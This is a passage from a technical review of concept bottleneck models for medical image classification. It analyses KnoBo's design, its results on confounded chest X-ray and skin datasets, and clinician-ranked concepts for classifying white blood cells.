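| Atelectasis | Doctors diagnosed atelectasis when imaging showed a collapsed lung | Is there lung collapse? |
| Aortic enlargement | A widened mediastinum, the space between the lungs, may indicate disease of the aorta | Is there a widened mediastinum on chest X-ray? |
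| Seborrheic keratosis | The lesions are raised, waxy and brown | Does the lesion have a waxy appearance? |

The supporting sentence lets a doctor trace a concept to its source, which was impossible with the list that Yan and colleagues used. But the source does not always show whether the concept suits the disease. The passage for Covid-19, for example, is about influenza. Ground-glass opacity does occur in Covid-19, so asking about it is reasonable, but the passage suggests that it will not distinguish the two infections well.

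The atelectasis example shows a gap in the rule against disease names. "Lung collapse" is the plain-English term for atelectasis, and in three of KnoBo's five confounded X-ray tests the model must distinguish atelectasis from effusion. A concept predictor for lung collapse is therefore close to a classifier for one of the two answers, already trained on outside images. If it improves the result, it does so through extra labelled examples of the disease rather than knowledge of the signs doctors use to recognise it.

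Yang and colleagues build one list of questions for chest X-rays and one for skin lesions, and use each across all ten datasets of that type. An earlier system, LaBo, also has a language model propose concepts, but it uses each dataset's training images to decide which ones to keep, so a confounder in those images can influence the choice. KnoBo avoids this, but as a result many of the questions on each list have little to do with any one diagnosis.

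### From 200 questions to 150

GPT-4 checks that each candidate question differs from those already on the list, concerns something visible in the image, and has enough positive and negative examples in the collection of reports to train a classifier. Yang and colleagues aimed for 200 questions per list and kept the 150 whose classifiers were most accurate. Selecting by accuracy favours findings that are easy to recognise in the available images, so it may remove rare but medically important ones.

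Unsuitable questions still remained in the lists. Two medical students rated 30 random concepts from each list on a scale from 1 to 4. The PubMed X-ray list averaged 3.70 for relevance to diagnosis but only 2.77 for whether a person could verify the finding from the image. The failures the students cited across all the lists included "Are there changes in appearance that develop slowly?", which no single X-ray can answer. They also found near-duplicates, such as two questions about ground-glass opacity.

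Some of the skin questions that the students judged irrelevant are more worrying for robustness, such as whether the lesion is on the extremities or whether it involves the face and scalp. In one of KnoBo's ten reversed-confounder tests, the confounder is whether the lesion is on the head or an extremity. A list with either question would give the label predictor the confounder directly as a concept, and a more accurate concept predictor would make the problem worse. Yang and colleagues do not report which lists contained these questions, so the questions may not have affected the main results.

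### Learning to recognise each finding

Each concept predictor is a logistic classifier,

$$g_c(x) = \sigma(x \cdot W_c),$$

where $x$ is the vector of image features from the pretrained encoder, $W_c$ holds the weights for concept $c$, and $\sigma$ turns the weighted sum into a probability. Its training examples come from images with accompanying text. For X-rays, these are from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays with reports by doctors.

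The researchers use a language model to infer the answers to KnoBo's questions from the doctors' reports, because the doctors did not answer the questions themselves. For each concept, they retrieve the 1,000 reports most similar in text to the question as likely positives and draw another 1,000 at random as likely negatives. They then run Flan-T5-XXL, an open language model, on each report. If the model gives "Yes" a higher probability than "No" as the next word, the image becomes a positive example, and otherwise a negative one. Labeling all 150 concepts takes 300,000 such runs, so Yang and colleagues chose a cheaper model than GPT-4 for this step.

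The paper reproduces one report that shows both the strength and the weakness of the method. The doctor noted low lung volumes, atelectasis at the base of both lungs, a heart of normal size, and no pleural effusion. That gives a clear "yes" for lung collapse and "no" for effusion. The report does not mention ground-glass opacity. The labelling scheme has no answer for "not stated", so a finding the report leaves out will usually be labelled absent. If radiologists omit findings that seem minor or irrelevant, some images that show a finding will be used as negative examples when training the classifier for it.

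Yang and colleagues varied this step and measured the effect on the average of diagnostic accuracy over the confounded and ordinary datasets. Replacing Flan-T5 with GPT-4 changed this score from 73.7 to 73.1 on X-rays and from 78.2 to 78.6 on skin lesions. Reducing the number of reports per concept from 2,000 to 100 lowered the X-ray score to 72.1. The method is therefore not very sensitive to the labeller or the amount of data, which is encouraging for rarer types of scan. But a diagnosis can be right even when the concept scores behind it are wrong, and the direct check on the concepts was small. Medical students judged the three highest-ranked images for a few example questions, and found more correct images among those ranked by the concept classifiers than among those CLIP ranked by similarity to the question.

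Human experts can also control how reports are translated into labels. *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (2026) cites XpertXAI, a system in which radiologists define which report phrases correspond to each concept.

The encoder is another possible source of error, because every concept predictor uses its features. Yang and colleagues trained it to match 243,334 frontal X-rays from MIMIC-CXR with short phrases that GPT-4 had extracted from the reports. Its documentation, *Model Card for WhyXrayCLIP*, warns that it may have learned shortcuts, such as telling patients apart instead of diseases. As with BioViL, the concept scores may therefore partly reflect a trait such as age if that trait is correlated with a finding in MIMIC-CXR.

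**Skin lesions.** Yang and colleagues found no collection of skin-lesion images with written reports, so they had GPT-4V, OpenAI's 2023 image-reading model, describe 56,590 images from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration archive, excluding any in the test datasets. They also trained the skin encoder on these descriptions, according to *Model Card for WhyLesionCLIP*.

GPT-4V's descriptions of skin images read like a dermatologist's notes. One puts a lesion at about 2.7 mm across and reports no atypical pigment network, blue-whitish veil or signs of regression, which are all criteria from the seven-point checklist. Yang and colleagues present the measurement as evidence that GPT-4V can read the scale in the photograph. The observations could still be wrong, even though they use the right terms. The skin concept predictors learn from a second model's interpretation of these descriptions,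 so any error that GPT-4V makes consistently becomes part of KnoBo's version of the concept. For X-rays, a doctor looked at every image. Yang and colleagues attribute KnoBo's weaker results on ordinary skin images to the smaller and poorer skin data.

### A sign for every weight

The label predictor multiplies the 150 concept probabilities by a table of weights $W$, with one weight for each pair of class and concept. Before training, a language model fills a second table, $W_{\text{prior}}$, with +1 where a finding should count for a diagnosis and −1 where it should count against it. The design would allow doctors to set these signs instead. Training then minimises the usual cross-entropy loss on the labels plus

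$$L_{\text{prior}} = \frac{1}{N \cdot N_C}\sum_{y,c}\big|\tanh(w_{y,c}) - w^{\text{prior}}_{y,c}\big|,$$

where $N$ is the number of classes and $N_C$ the number of concepts. The function $\tanh$ squeezes each weight into the range from −1 to 1, so that the two tables are on the same scale. For a finding with a prior of +1, the penalty before averaging works out as follows.

| Learned weight | tanh of the weight | Penalty |
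|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| −2 | −0.96 | 1.96 |

This penalty is a soft constraint, and it is especially weak on any single weight. A task with two classes and 150 concepts has 300 weights, so moving one from 2 to −2 raises the averaged penalty by only $1.93/300$, or about 0.006, whereas a model that gives both classes even odds has a cross-entropy of 0.69. Training can therefore reverse the sign that the language model assigned to one finding with almost no increase in the penalty, while reversing every sign would add 1.93. The penalty should work best against a confounder that the model can use only by shifting many weights slightly in the wrong direction. It would help much less when a single concept score, such as one for the location of a lesion, is enough to identify the confounder.

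The shape of $\tanh$ adds to this, because the prior's pull on a weight is proportional to $1 - \tanh^2(w)$, which is 1 at $w = 0$ but only 0.07 at $w = -2$. The prior therefore pulls hardest on weights that the data leave near zero, and hardly at all on weights that the data have already moved far in the wrong direction.

The prior also contains less information than many clinical rules. The seven-point checklist gives an atypical pigment network twice the weight of irregular dots, but both would be +1 in KnoBo's table. The penalty keeps falling as a weight grows in the direction the prior specifies, so it favours large weights for every finding, and the training data determine their relative sizes.

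A more basic limitation is that the table has no value for "irrelevant". For example, one question in the paper's overview diagram is whether the trachea is in the midline, which should matter little for telling Covid-19 from another viral pneumonia. The language model must still assign it a positive or negative sign. With a prior of +1, the sensible weight of zero incurs a penalty of 1, while a weight of 2 incurs almost none. With an entry of 0, the penalty would have been zero at a weight of zero and 0.96 at a weight of 2. Because KnoBo uses the same 150 questions for every X-ray task, irrelevant questions must be common.

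How much harm this does depends on the signs for the other classes. In a two-class task with the usual softmax output, a concept affects the prediction only through the difference between its two weights. If the language model gives an irrelevant finding the same sign for both diseases, the prior pushes both weights in the same direction and the effect cancels out. If it gives them opposite signs, the prior drives the weights apart, and training has to bring them back together.

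## KnoBo: what the tests on 20 datasets show

Yang and colleagues tested KnoBo on 20 datasets, half of chest X-rays and half of skin lesions. On the ten with a planted confounder, KnoBo was far more accurate than an ordinary network when the confounder was reversed. They credit the gain to the knowledge in medical documents. But KnoBo differs from an ordinary network in several other ways, and the paper's comparisons suggest that the documents contribute very little.

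### The datasets and the competing models

In all the confounded skin datasets, the classes are benign and malignant. In three of the X-ray datasets, the classes are atelectasis and effusion, and in the other two they are some finding and no finding. The training sets have 1,800 to 5,000 images. In the age tests, "young" means 30 or under, and "old" means at least 60 for X-rays and at least 70 for skin lesions. The position test compares patients who stood for the X-ray with patients who lay down because they could not stand.

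Yang and colleagues split the ten ordinary datasets at random, with no planted confounder. Each dataset has two to seven diagnoses, and the test sets range from 20 to 2,317 images.

KnoBo had six competitors, all built on networks pretrained on the same medical images:

- **ViT-L/14**, the vision transformer, with all its weights trained further on each task.
- **DenseNet-121**, an older convolutional network, trained in the same way.
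- **Linear probe**, which freezes the transformer and trains only a linear layer on its features.
- **LSL**, short for language-shaped learning, which trains the transformer on KnoBo's concept labels and then fits a linear layer to its features, with no bottleneck.
- **PCBM-h**, the post-hoc CBM with its residual path, here using KnoBo's concept list.
- **LaBo**, the earlier CBM that chooses its concepts with the help of each task's training images.

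None of the six methods was designed to resist confounders. Yang and colleagues cite several studies in which methods that were did no better than ordinary training, and the two that Yan and colleagues tried on chest X-rays failed.

### Accuracy after the reversal

The table gives OOD accuracy (%) on the reversed test sets for KnoBo and three of its competitors.

| Confounder | Fine-tuned ViT | Linear probe | LSL | KnoBo |
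|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray: sex | 30.9 | 46.7 | 74.3 | 78.6 |
| X-ray: age | 3.2 | 11.4 | 53.8 | 38.8 |
| X-ray: position | 2.7 | 17.0 | 39.0 | 45.3 |
| X-ray: race | 48.2 | 71.4 | 76.4 | 79.0 |
| X-ray: source collection | 0.1 | 6.8 | 31.8 | 52.3 |
| **X-ray average** | 17.0 | 30.7 | 55.1 | 58.8 |
| Skin: sex | 69.0 | 69.7 | 78.3 | 79.7 |
| Skin: age | 61.3 | 60.7 | 66.0 | 67.7 |
| Skin: body site | 38.3 | 37.2 | 50.2 | 58.8 |
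| Skin: skin colour | 59.2 | 65.8 | 73.1 | 75.8 |
| Skin: hospital | 10.0 | 27.1 | 27.9 | 77.5 |
| **Skin average** | 47.6 | 52.1 | 59.1 | 70.5 |

KnoBo has the best OOD score of all seven models on eight of the ten tests. LSL beats it on X-rays confounded by age, and LaBo beats it on the skin-colour test. DenseNet averages 20.9% on X-rays and 50.3% on skin lesions, while LaBo averages 34.8% and 51.4%. PCBM-h averages 30.6% and 52.0%, almost the same as the linear probe, so its residual path cancels the protection of the bottleneck, as it did in the tests by Yan and colleagues.

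KnoBo's reported skin average of 70.5% looks like an error. Its five scores average 71.9%, and the first four average exactly 70.5%, so Yang and colleagues may have left out the hospital test. If so, the reported average is too low.

The abstract reports an average improvement of 32.4%, which is the mean of KnoBo's leads over the fine-tuned transformer: 41.8 percentage points on X-rays and 22.9 on skin lesions. The figure is correct, but the comparison favors KnoBo because that transformer has the lowest OOD accuracy of all seven models on both kinds of image. Freezing the transformer and training only a linear layer closes 13.7 points of the 41.8-point gap on X-rays without using any concepts.

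It also describes a complete reversal, which few hospitals would ever meet. Suppose that a share $q$ of a hospital's images follow the old pairing of confounder and class, and the rest follow the reversed one. A model's accuracy there is roughly

$$q \cdot \text{ID} + (1-q)\cdot \text{OOD}.$$

On X-rays, KnoBo averages 89.7% ID and the transformer 96.7%, and KnoBo is the better choice unless more than about 86% of the images still follow the old pairing. On skin lesions, the ID averages are 86.0% and 95.6%, and the break-even point is about 70%. When the confounder is unrelated to the class ($q = 1/2$), KnoBo leads by 17.5 points on X-rays and 6.7 on skin lesions.

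On three of the five X-ray tests, however, KnoBo does no better than chance. Its accuracy is lowest on age, at 38.8%. Its 45.3% on position comes from only 300 test images, with a standard error of almost three points, so its true accuracy could be at chance or slightly below. The 52.3% on source collection is about one and a half standard errors above chance. The gap between ID and OOD accuracy suggests that age and position each determine about half of KnoBo's answers, and source collection 39%. The shares for sex and race are only 10% and 5%.

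Some of the difficulty with patient position may be medical, as it may be with age. Fluid around the lung (effusion) settles at the bottom of the chest when a patient stands and spreads out behind the lung when the patient lies down, so the effusion itself looks different in the two groups.

The CBM of Yan and colleagues scored 50.7% on its own age test, which, like KnoBo's, used the NIH collection. This score doesn't show that it is more robust than KnoBo, because the two tests drew the age groups differently and the models had different image encoders.

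### The price on ordinary images

KnoBo loses little accuracy on ordinary X-rays but a good deal on skin lesions.

| Model | Ordinary X-rays (%) | Ordinary skin lesions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned ViT | 70.2 | 84.3 |
| DenseNet | 66.0 | 71.0 |
| Linear probe | 73.8 | 82.8 |
| LSL | 67.0 | 77.2 |
| PCBM-h | 74.7 | 81.7 |
| LaBo | 72.1 | 80.0 |
| KnoBo | 73.1 | 78.1 |

KnoBo clearly lost on one X-ray dataset, COVID-QU, which is not apparent from the X-ray average. On this dataset, which has four classes and 2,114 test images, KnoBo scored 88.0% and the fine-tuned transformer 96.5%. KnoBo had the best score on two other X-ray datasets, Pneumonia and Open-i, but led the linear probe by only 1.5 and 0.2 points.

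On the five skin lesion datasets, KnoBo averages 6.2 points below the transformer. That figure understates the gap because one dataset has only 20 test images, of which each model got 15 right. Without that dataset, KnoBo averages 78.8% and the transformer 86.6%, a gap of 7.8 points.

Yang and colleagues also combine the confounded and ordinary results into an overall score, on which KnoBo ranks first for both kinds of image. For X-rays it leads the next model by 4.7 points. For skin lesions it scores 78.2 to the fine-tuned transformer's 77.9, but leaving out the 20-image dataset puts the transformer slightly ahead, even with KnoBo's OOD average corrected to 71.9%. A clinic with no reason to suspect a confounder would do better with the ordinary network for skin lesions.

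### Concept labels without a bottleneck

LSL is the most informative competitor, because Yang and colleagues included it to separate the effect of the knowledge from the effect of the interpretable structure. It learns from the same images and the same yes-or-no concept labels as KnoBo's concept predictors. For an image and a concept phrase with similarity $s$, it minimises

$$y\,\max(0,\ 0.6 - s) + (1-y)\,s,$$

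where $y$ is 1 if the report implies that the finding is present and 0 otherwise. This pulls an image towards the phrases that describe it, until the similarity reaches 0.6, and pushes it away from the others. A linear layer then learns the diagnosis from all the image features. Nothing forces that layer to use the concepts.

On X-rays, KnoBo's OOD accuracy is 28 points higher than the linear probe's. LSL, which has no bottleneck, achieves 24 points of that gain, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on the bottleneck. On skin lesions, LSL achieves only seven of KnoBo's 18 points of improvement, which seems to favour the bottleneck.

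KnoBo's advantage over LSL is almost entirely limited to confounders that concern where an image came from. Its largest leads are 20.5 points when the confounder is the X-ray's source collection and 49.6 points when it is the hospital that photographed the skin lesion. On the other eight tests, its lead averages 1.6 points. On the four X-ray tests among these, the average is slightly below zero because LSL does 15 points better when the confounder is age.

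A plausible explanation is that a hospital's camera or image processing affects contrast, colour and framing across the whole picture, and many of the encoder's features register these differences. LSL's final layer can use those features, and it scored 99.6% ID on the hospital test. Few of KnoBo's concepts should vary with the make of a camera. Age, however, changes the body, so scores for heart size or clear lungs can legitimately vary with it. Yang and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it rests on only two datasets.

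LSL also loses accuracy on ordinary X-rays, a loss that KnoBo mostly avoids. LSL scored 67.0% on them, almost seven points below the linear probe, and in the age test its ID accuracy was 79.8%, compared with the probe's 95.0%. Training on the concept labels seems to have removed some information about age from the features, and some that was useful for diagnosis. For X-rays, the best argument for the bottleneck may be that it gives similar robustness while preserving more ordinary accuracy. That argument doesn't hold for skin lesions, where LSL averages 81.5% on ordinary images and KnoBo 78.8% when the 20-image dataset, on which LSL did badly, is excluded.

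### Removing one part at a time

Yang and colleagues also removed two parts of KnoBo, one at a time. In one version they replaced the trained concept predictors with CLIP, using its similarity between the image and each question as the concept score, much as Yan and colleagues had done with BioViL. In the other they kept the predictors but dropped the parameter prior, with its table of signs. "Average" is the mean of the ID and OOD scores, and "overall" is the mean of that average and ordinary accuracy.

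| Version | ID | OOD | Gap | Average | Ordinary | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray, full model | 89.7 | 58.8 | 30.9 | 74.3 | 73.1 | 73.7 |
| X-ray, no trained concept predictors | 87.8 | 51.5 | 36.3 | 69.6 | 70.1 | 69.9 |
| X-ray, no parameter prior | 91.6 | 48.1 | 43.5 | 69.8 | 73.6 | 71.7 |
| Skin, full model | 86.0 | 70.5 | 15.5 | 78.3 | 78.1 | 78.2 |
| Skin, no trained concept predictors | 83.7 | 69.4 | 14.3 | 76.6 | 70.2 | 73.4 |
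| Skin, no parameter prior | 86.5 | 69.1 | 17.4 | 77.8 | 78.4 | 78.1 |

For X-rays, the parameter prior matters most under distribution shift. Removing it lowers out-of-distribution accuracy by 10.7 points and raises in-distribution accuracy by 1.9, as expected if the label predictor goes back to using the confounder. Removing the trained concept predictors lowers out-of-distribution accuracy by 7.3 points and accuracy on ordinary X-rays by three.

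Without the parameter prior, KnoBo scores 48.1% OOD on X-rays, seven points below LSL, which has no parameter prior either. The bottleneck alone therefore has no advantage over training on the concept labels for X-rays, and the full model's small lead over LSL there depends on the prior. On skin lesions, KnoBo stays ten points ahead of LSL without the prior, but the hospital test probably explains most of that lead, as it does for the full model.

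Training the concept predictors helps mainly on ordinary skin images, where it adds almost eight points, and its effect on skin OOD accuracy is doubtful. Each gap in the table is the difference between the two scores beside it, but the paper prints skin gaps of 14.1, 11.5 and 16.6. The 14.1 is consistent with the corrected OOD average of 71.9%. If the other two printed gaps are also right, the OOD scores should be 72.2% without the trained concept predictors and 69.9% without the parameter prior, and training the concept predictors would have made no difference to robustness on skin lesions.

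Some of the parameter prior's effect may have nothing to do with its medical content, because almost any penalty on the weights makes it harder for a model to fit a confounder closely. To isolate the effect of the medical content, researchers could shuffle the signs among the findings, or replace the table with an ordinary penalty on large weights. Yang and colleagues report neither test. Shuffling the signs would also show whether the language model's judgment about each finding matters, or whether any influence on the weights from outside the training data would help as much.

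### Documents against a bare prompt

Yang and colleagues also compared five concept lists of 150 questions each. GPT-4 wrote one list from its own knowledge and the other four from passages in different document collections. The rest of the method stayed the same. In the table, "confounded" is the average of ID and OOD accuracy.

| Source of the concepts | X-ray: confounded | Ordinary | Overall | Skin: confounded | Ordinary | Overall |
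|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 without documents | 72.9 | 72.8 | 72.9 | 78.4 | 77.0 | 77.7 |
| Medical textbooks | 72.0 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 77.5 | 78.3 | 77.9 |
| Wikipedia | 72.8 | 72.7 | 72.8 | 77.6 | 77.9 | 77.8 |
| StatPearls | 73.4 | 72.0 | 72.7 | 77.1 | 79.1 | 78.1 |
| PubMed | 74.3 | 73.1 | 73.7 | 78.3 | 78.1 | 78.2 |

The knowledge sources hardly differ in overall score, with 1.3 points between the best and worst for X-rays and 0.5 for skin lesions. PubMed beats the bare prompt overall by 0.8 points for X-rays and 0.5 for skin lesions. On confounded skin lesions, the bare prompt scores highest. Textbooks score lowest for X-rays.

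Differences this small, such as PubMed's lead of 0.8, may well be noise. The scores have no error bars, but other experiments in the paper give some idea of how much they vary for unimportant reasons. KnoBo's X-ray OOD accuracy fell by two points when GPT-4 replaced Flan-T5 for labelling the reports, although GPT-4 is the stronger model. Increasing the number of labelled reports per concept from 500 to 1,000 lowered the overall X-ray score by 0.1.

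All the main results used the PubMed list. With the textbook list, KnoBo's average on the confounded X-rays would have been 72.0%, only one point above LSL's 71.0%.

Yang and colleagues explain PubMed's result partly by the variety of its concepts. They measure variety as the average dissimilarity between pairs of questions in a list,

$$\text{Diversity}(C) = \frac{1}{|C|^2-|C|}\sum_{i \neq j}\big(1 - \text{sim}(c_i, c_j)\big),$$

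where a language model that turns sentences into vectors supplies the similarity. For X-rays, PubMed's list is the most varied, at 0.619, and the bare prompt's is among the least varied, at 0.542. But the textbook list is more varied than the prompt's, at 0.585, and less accurate. For skin lesions PubMed's list, at 0.341, is less varied than those from textbooks, Wikipedia and StatPearls. The abstract's statement that PubMed outperforms the other resources on diversity is true only for X-rays.

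The medical students who rated the lists did not prefer those drawn from documents either. For X-rays, they rated the list from the prompt alone above the PubMed list, giving it 3.83 out of 4 for relevance and 3.03 for whether a person could verify the finding in the image. The clear benefit of the documents is that they give doctors a source to check.

GPT-4 had presumably learned plenty of medicine before it read any retrieved passages, so all five lists contain medical knowledge. Comparing them therefore measures only the value of retrieving documents, which is small, and can't show how much medical knowledge itself helps.

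### Concept predictors trained on other images

The gain may also come from training KnoBo's concept predictors on separate data. Only the label predictor is trained on the confounded images, and it cannot create a new score for the patient's sex. Any fixed set of scores learned from other data might offer some of this protection, even without medical names.

The linear probe scored only 30.7% OOD even though its encoder also learned from MIMIC-CXR, so clean outside images are not enough by themselves. The probe can combine all the encoder's features freely, which lets it find whatever direction best separates the confounded groups. KnoBo is limited to 150 preset directions.

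Yang and colleagues tested whether KnoBo's gain comes from using fewer inputs. They gave KnoBo random subsets of its concepts and gave the linear probe equally large random subsets of the encoder's features. KnoBo did better at every size, so having fewer inputs cannot fully explain the gain. But the concept scores had extra training on labelled outside images and the features did not, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the concepts' medical meaning from the effect of that training.

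To test whether the medical content of the concepts matters, researchers could replace them with meaningless ones. For X-rays, they could ask 150 questions about the reports that have nothing to do with disease, such as whether a report has an even number of words. They would label the same number of MIMIC-CXR images for each question, train the same kind of classifier and repeat the ten tests. Meaningless concepts have no medically correct signs, so the fair comparison is with KnoBo without its parameter prior, which scores 48.1% OOD on X-rays. A result close to that would mean that the medical content contributes little, while one close to the linear probe's 30.7% would mean that it contributes a lot. A tougher version would use real findings that have no bearing on the diagnosis, such as old rib fractures, because a classifier can learn those from the image.

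Such a control is more than a formality, since meaningless concepts can do surprisingly well on ordinary data. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, studied CBMs in which random projections of the image features stand in for the concept scores. Suppose the features $a$ vary along only $m$ independent directions, which form the columns of a matrix $U$. Let the scores be $c = \sigma(Pa)$, where $P$ is a random matrix with at least $m$ rows and $\sigma$ is a function that can be inverted. The label predictor can then recover the features exactly:

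$$a = U(PU)^{\dagger}\,\sigma^{-1}(c),$$

where $\dagger$ marks a generalised inverse. A bottleneck of nonsense scores would lose nothing, and the model could be as accurate as one without a bottleneck.

KnoBo's concept predictors have the same form, a weighted sum of features followed by an invertible function. Its linear label predictor cannot undo that function exactly, but it could undo much of it because the function is nearly linear in the middle of its range. If the encoder's features vary mainly along 150 directions or fewer, KnoBo's scores could contain almost all the information in the features, including which hospital an image came from. This is leakage, and giving the concepts good medical names does not prevent it. The ablation fits this account, since the label predictor relied more on the confounder when the parameter prior stopped restricting its weights.

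Concept predictors trained on other images may also score the task's images wrongly. Schmalwasser and colleagues derive an upper bound on this error, which grows as the two sets of images become easier to tell apart. As a practical check, they propose training a classifier to separate the two sets. The X-ray collections in KnoBo's tests would probably do badly on this check, because the fine-tuned transformer told NIH images from CheXpert images with 99.9% accuracy. A loose bound does not prove that the scores are wrong, but it gives less assurance that "lung collapse" means the same thing in a new collection, even when a model is robust to a planted confounder.

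### Replications and related tests

As of December 2026, no other group appears to have published a replication of KnoBo's tests, or the control with meaningless concepts. The code has been public since 2024, and ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists it under the permissive MIT licence, so access to the method isn't the obstacle.

Related work has mostly cited KnoBo without running it. In *Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification*, He, Tang and colleagues (2025) describe it as a way to make CBMs less sensitive to domain shift. They object that such methods need extra training or a vision-language model in use, which makes them hard to deploy quickly at a new site. Their experiments compare CBMs other than KnoBo.

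*A Tool Bottleneck Framework for Clinically-Informed and Interpretable Medical Image Understanding* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also leaves KnoBo out of its comparisons, but its results bear on how much the choice of concepts matters. Its bottleneck consists of the outputs of medical image tools, such as one that outlines cell nuclei and one that detects pigment networks. These outputs are maps of the image instead of single scores, so the model is similar to a CBM but not strictly one. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals, it scored 92.3%, compared with 88.6% for an ordinary network. A medical language model chose three tools for each image. Using every tissue tool instead changed accuracy by 0.2 points on Camelyon17, but choosing tools improved accuracy by 2.2 points in telling benign from malignant skin lesions. As with KnoBo's five concept lists, choosing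 carefully among sensible options made only a modest difference.

A bottleneck may also help less with a real change of setting than with a planted confounder. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) tested a medical CBM on ultrasound images from a clinical group unlike its training data. The CBM performed much like the baseline on these images until its developers corrected it by intervening on its concepts. That model and its data differ from KnoBo's in too many ways for a direct comparison.

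Yang and colleagues note that KnoBo needs a large collection of medical images with accompanying text, which rules it out for many rare conditions. They also point out that medical experts do not fail in the ways their tests expose, and they advise using such models together with doctors.

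## Clinicians' rankings of which findings matter: blood cells and skin disease

KnoBo's table of signs records whether a finding counts for or against a diagnosis, but not how much it matters. In *Integrating Clinical Knowledge into Concept Bottleneck Models*, Pang, Ke and colleagues (2024) asked a pathologist only how much each finding matters for recognising each type of white blood cell. They then trained a CBM to give the findings importance similar to the pathologist's rankings, and tested it on images from other laboratories, with different stains and microscopes and no planted confounder. They also tried random rankings, a test close to the shuffled-signs control missing from the KnoBo experiments.

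### What the pathologist ranked

The model sorts white blood cells into five types using 11 concepts, such as the shape of the nucleus and the colour of the granules in the surrounding cytoplasm. *WBCAtt+* (Tsutsui, Pang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the same research group chose these concepts with pathologists and labelled about 10,300 images. The annotators knew each cell's type, so some labels may reflect how that type is expected to look rather than what the image shows.

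One pathologist looked at 50 images, ten of each type, and rated the importance of every concept as High, Mid or Low. Pang and colleagues averaged her ratings for each type.

| Concept | Basophil and eosinophil | Lymphocyte and monocyte | Neutrophil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granule colour | High | Low | High |
| Presence of granules | High | Mid | High |
| Granule type | Low | Low | High |
| Nucleus shape | Mid | High | High |
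| Chromatin density, vacuoles, cytoplasm texture, cytoplasm colour | Low | High | Low |
| Cell size, cell shape, ratio of nucleus to cytoplasm | Low | Mid | Low |

Basophils and eosinophils have identical ratings, as do lymphocytes and monocytes. The ranking can therefore direct the model to granule colour, but the model still has to learn from the training labels that red granules indicate an eosinophil and purple granules a basophil.

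A second pathologist might have disagreed with some of these ratings. Tsutsui and colleagues found that, of all the attributes, a high ratio of nucleus to cytoplasm correlated most strongly with lymphocytes (0.91), but the pathologist rated it only Mid. She rated granule type Low for basophils and eosinophils, although it is one of the two attributes that correlate most strongly with those cells. Because only one pathologist rated the attributes, we can't tell how much of the ranking is shared medical knowledge and how much is personal habit.

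### Turning the ranking into a loss

To measure how much the model relies on concept $l$, Pang and colleagues set its scores to zero and recompute the class probabilities. The importance of the concept for class $k$ is the size of the change:

$$\Delta Y_{k,l} = \big|\hat{y}_k - \hat{y}_{(\hat{c}_l \to 0)k}\big|.$$

Two alignment losses push this importance towards 1 for concepts rated High ($l_H$) and towards 0 for those rated Low ($l_L$):

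$$L_{\text{High}} = \sum_{l_H}\sum_k |1-\Delta Y_{k,l_H}|, \qquad L_{\text{Low}} = \sum_{l_L}\sum_k |\Delta Y_{k,l_L}|.$$

Training adds both to the usual losses for concepts and classes, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$. Concepts rated Mid have no alignment loss.

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.90 to the correct label for an eosinophil. The first row below uses the numbers from Pang and colleagues' illustration of their aim, and the second describes an imaginary model that relies on the wrong finding. Both rows give only the probability of "eosinophil".

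| Model | Probability without granule colour (High) | Probability without cell shape (Low) | High loss | Low loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on granule colour | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.61 |
| Relies on cell shape | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 1.25 |

The printed formulas, however, sum over all classes, although the ratings differ by class. Granule colour is High for eosinophils and Low for monocytes, so the formulas, taken literally, include it in both sums. Its two terms for any class would then add up to $(1-\Delta Y)+\Delta Y = 1$ whatever the model did, so they would have no effect on training. The same would happen to six of the 11 concepts.

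The actual code appears to use the ratings class by class. Alignment raised the importance of granule colour from 0.20 to 0.40 for eosinophils and lowered it from 0.09 to 0.03 for lymphocytes, which a loss that treated all classes alike would be unlikely to do. The ordinary CBM also needed less correction than the paper's introduction implies. For eosinophils, it already gave granule colour an importance of 0.20 and cell shape 0.03, whereas the introduction describes a model that treats the two equally.

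The High loss may be a drawback under distribution shift because it pushes the model to depend on every High concept. It reaches zero only if removing any one of them changes the probability by 1. Neutrophils have four High concepts, and a person who sees the typical segmented nucleus can recognise the cell even if its granules are an odd colour. A model that fully satisfied this loss could not.

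### Blood cells from other laboratories

The training images came from healthy people at a hospital in Barcelona. According to *DAFFNet* (2024), a paper on classifying blood cells, the laboratory used May Grünwald-Giemsa stain and a CellaVision DM96 imaging device. The two outside test sets are SciRep, with 2,019 images, and RaabinWBC, with 4,339.

Pang and colleagues report macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and averages the results over classes, so rare cell types count as much as common ones. They tested two concept predictors, the convolutional network VGG16 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. They paired each with a label predictor that was either linear or a small neural network with 20 or 128 hidden units. The table gives F1 (%) with 95% confidence intervals from three training runs.

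| Model | RaabinWBC, ordinary CBM | RaabinWBC, with ranking | SciRep, ordinary CBM | SciRep, with ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, linear | 51.01 ± 2.40 | 54.45 ± 5.59 | 68.99 ± 3.35 | 70.22 ± 0.28 |
| VGG16, 20 units | 52.06 ± 5.83 | 53.29 ± 4.77 | 66.91 ± 3.95 | 70.02 ± 6.48 |
| VGG16, 128 units | 54.45 ± 3.14 | 58.40 ± 5.55 | 66.31 ± 3.73 | 70.50 ± 2.94 |
| ViT-B/16, linear | 41.19 ± 10.68 | 47.27 ± 6.46 | 75.24 ± 5.88 | 77.04 ± 1.56 |
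| ViT-B/16, 20 units | 40.03 ± 9.05 | 48.13 ± 5.17 | 71.54 ± 2.22 | 75.45 ± 1.75 |
| ViT-B/16, 128 units | 43.64 ± 6.67 | 49.75 ± 2.39 | 76.39 ± 4.54 | 80.15 ± 3.19 |

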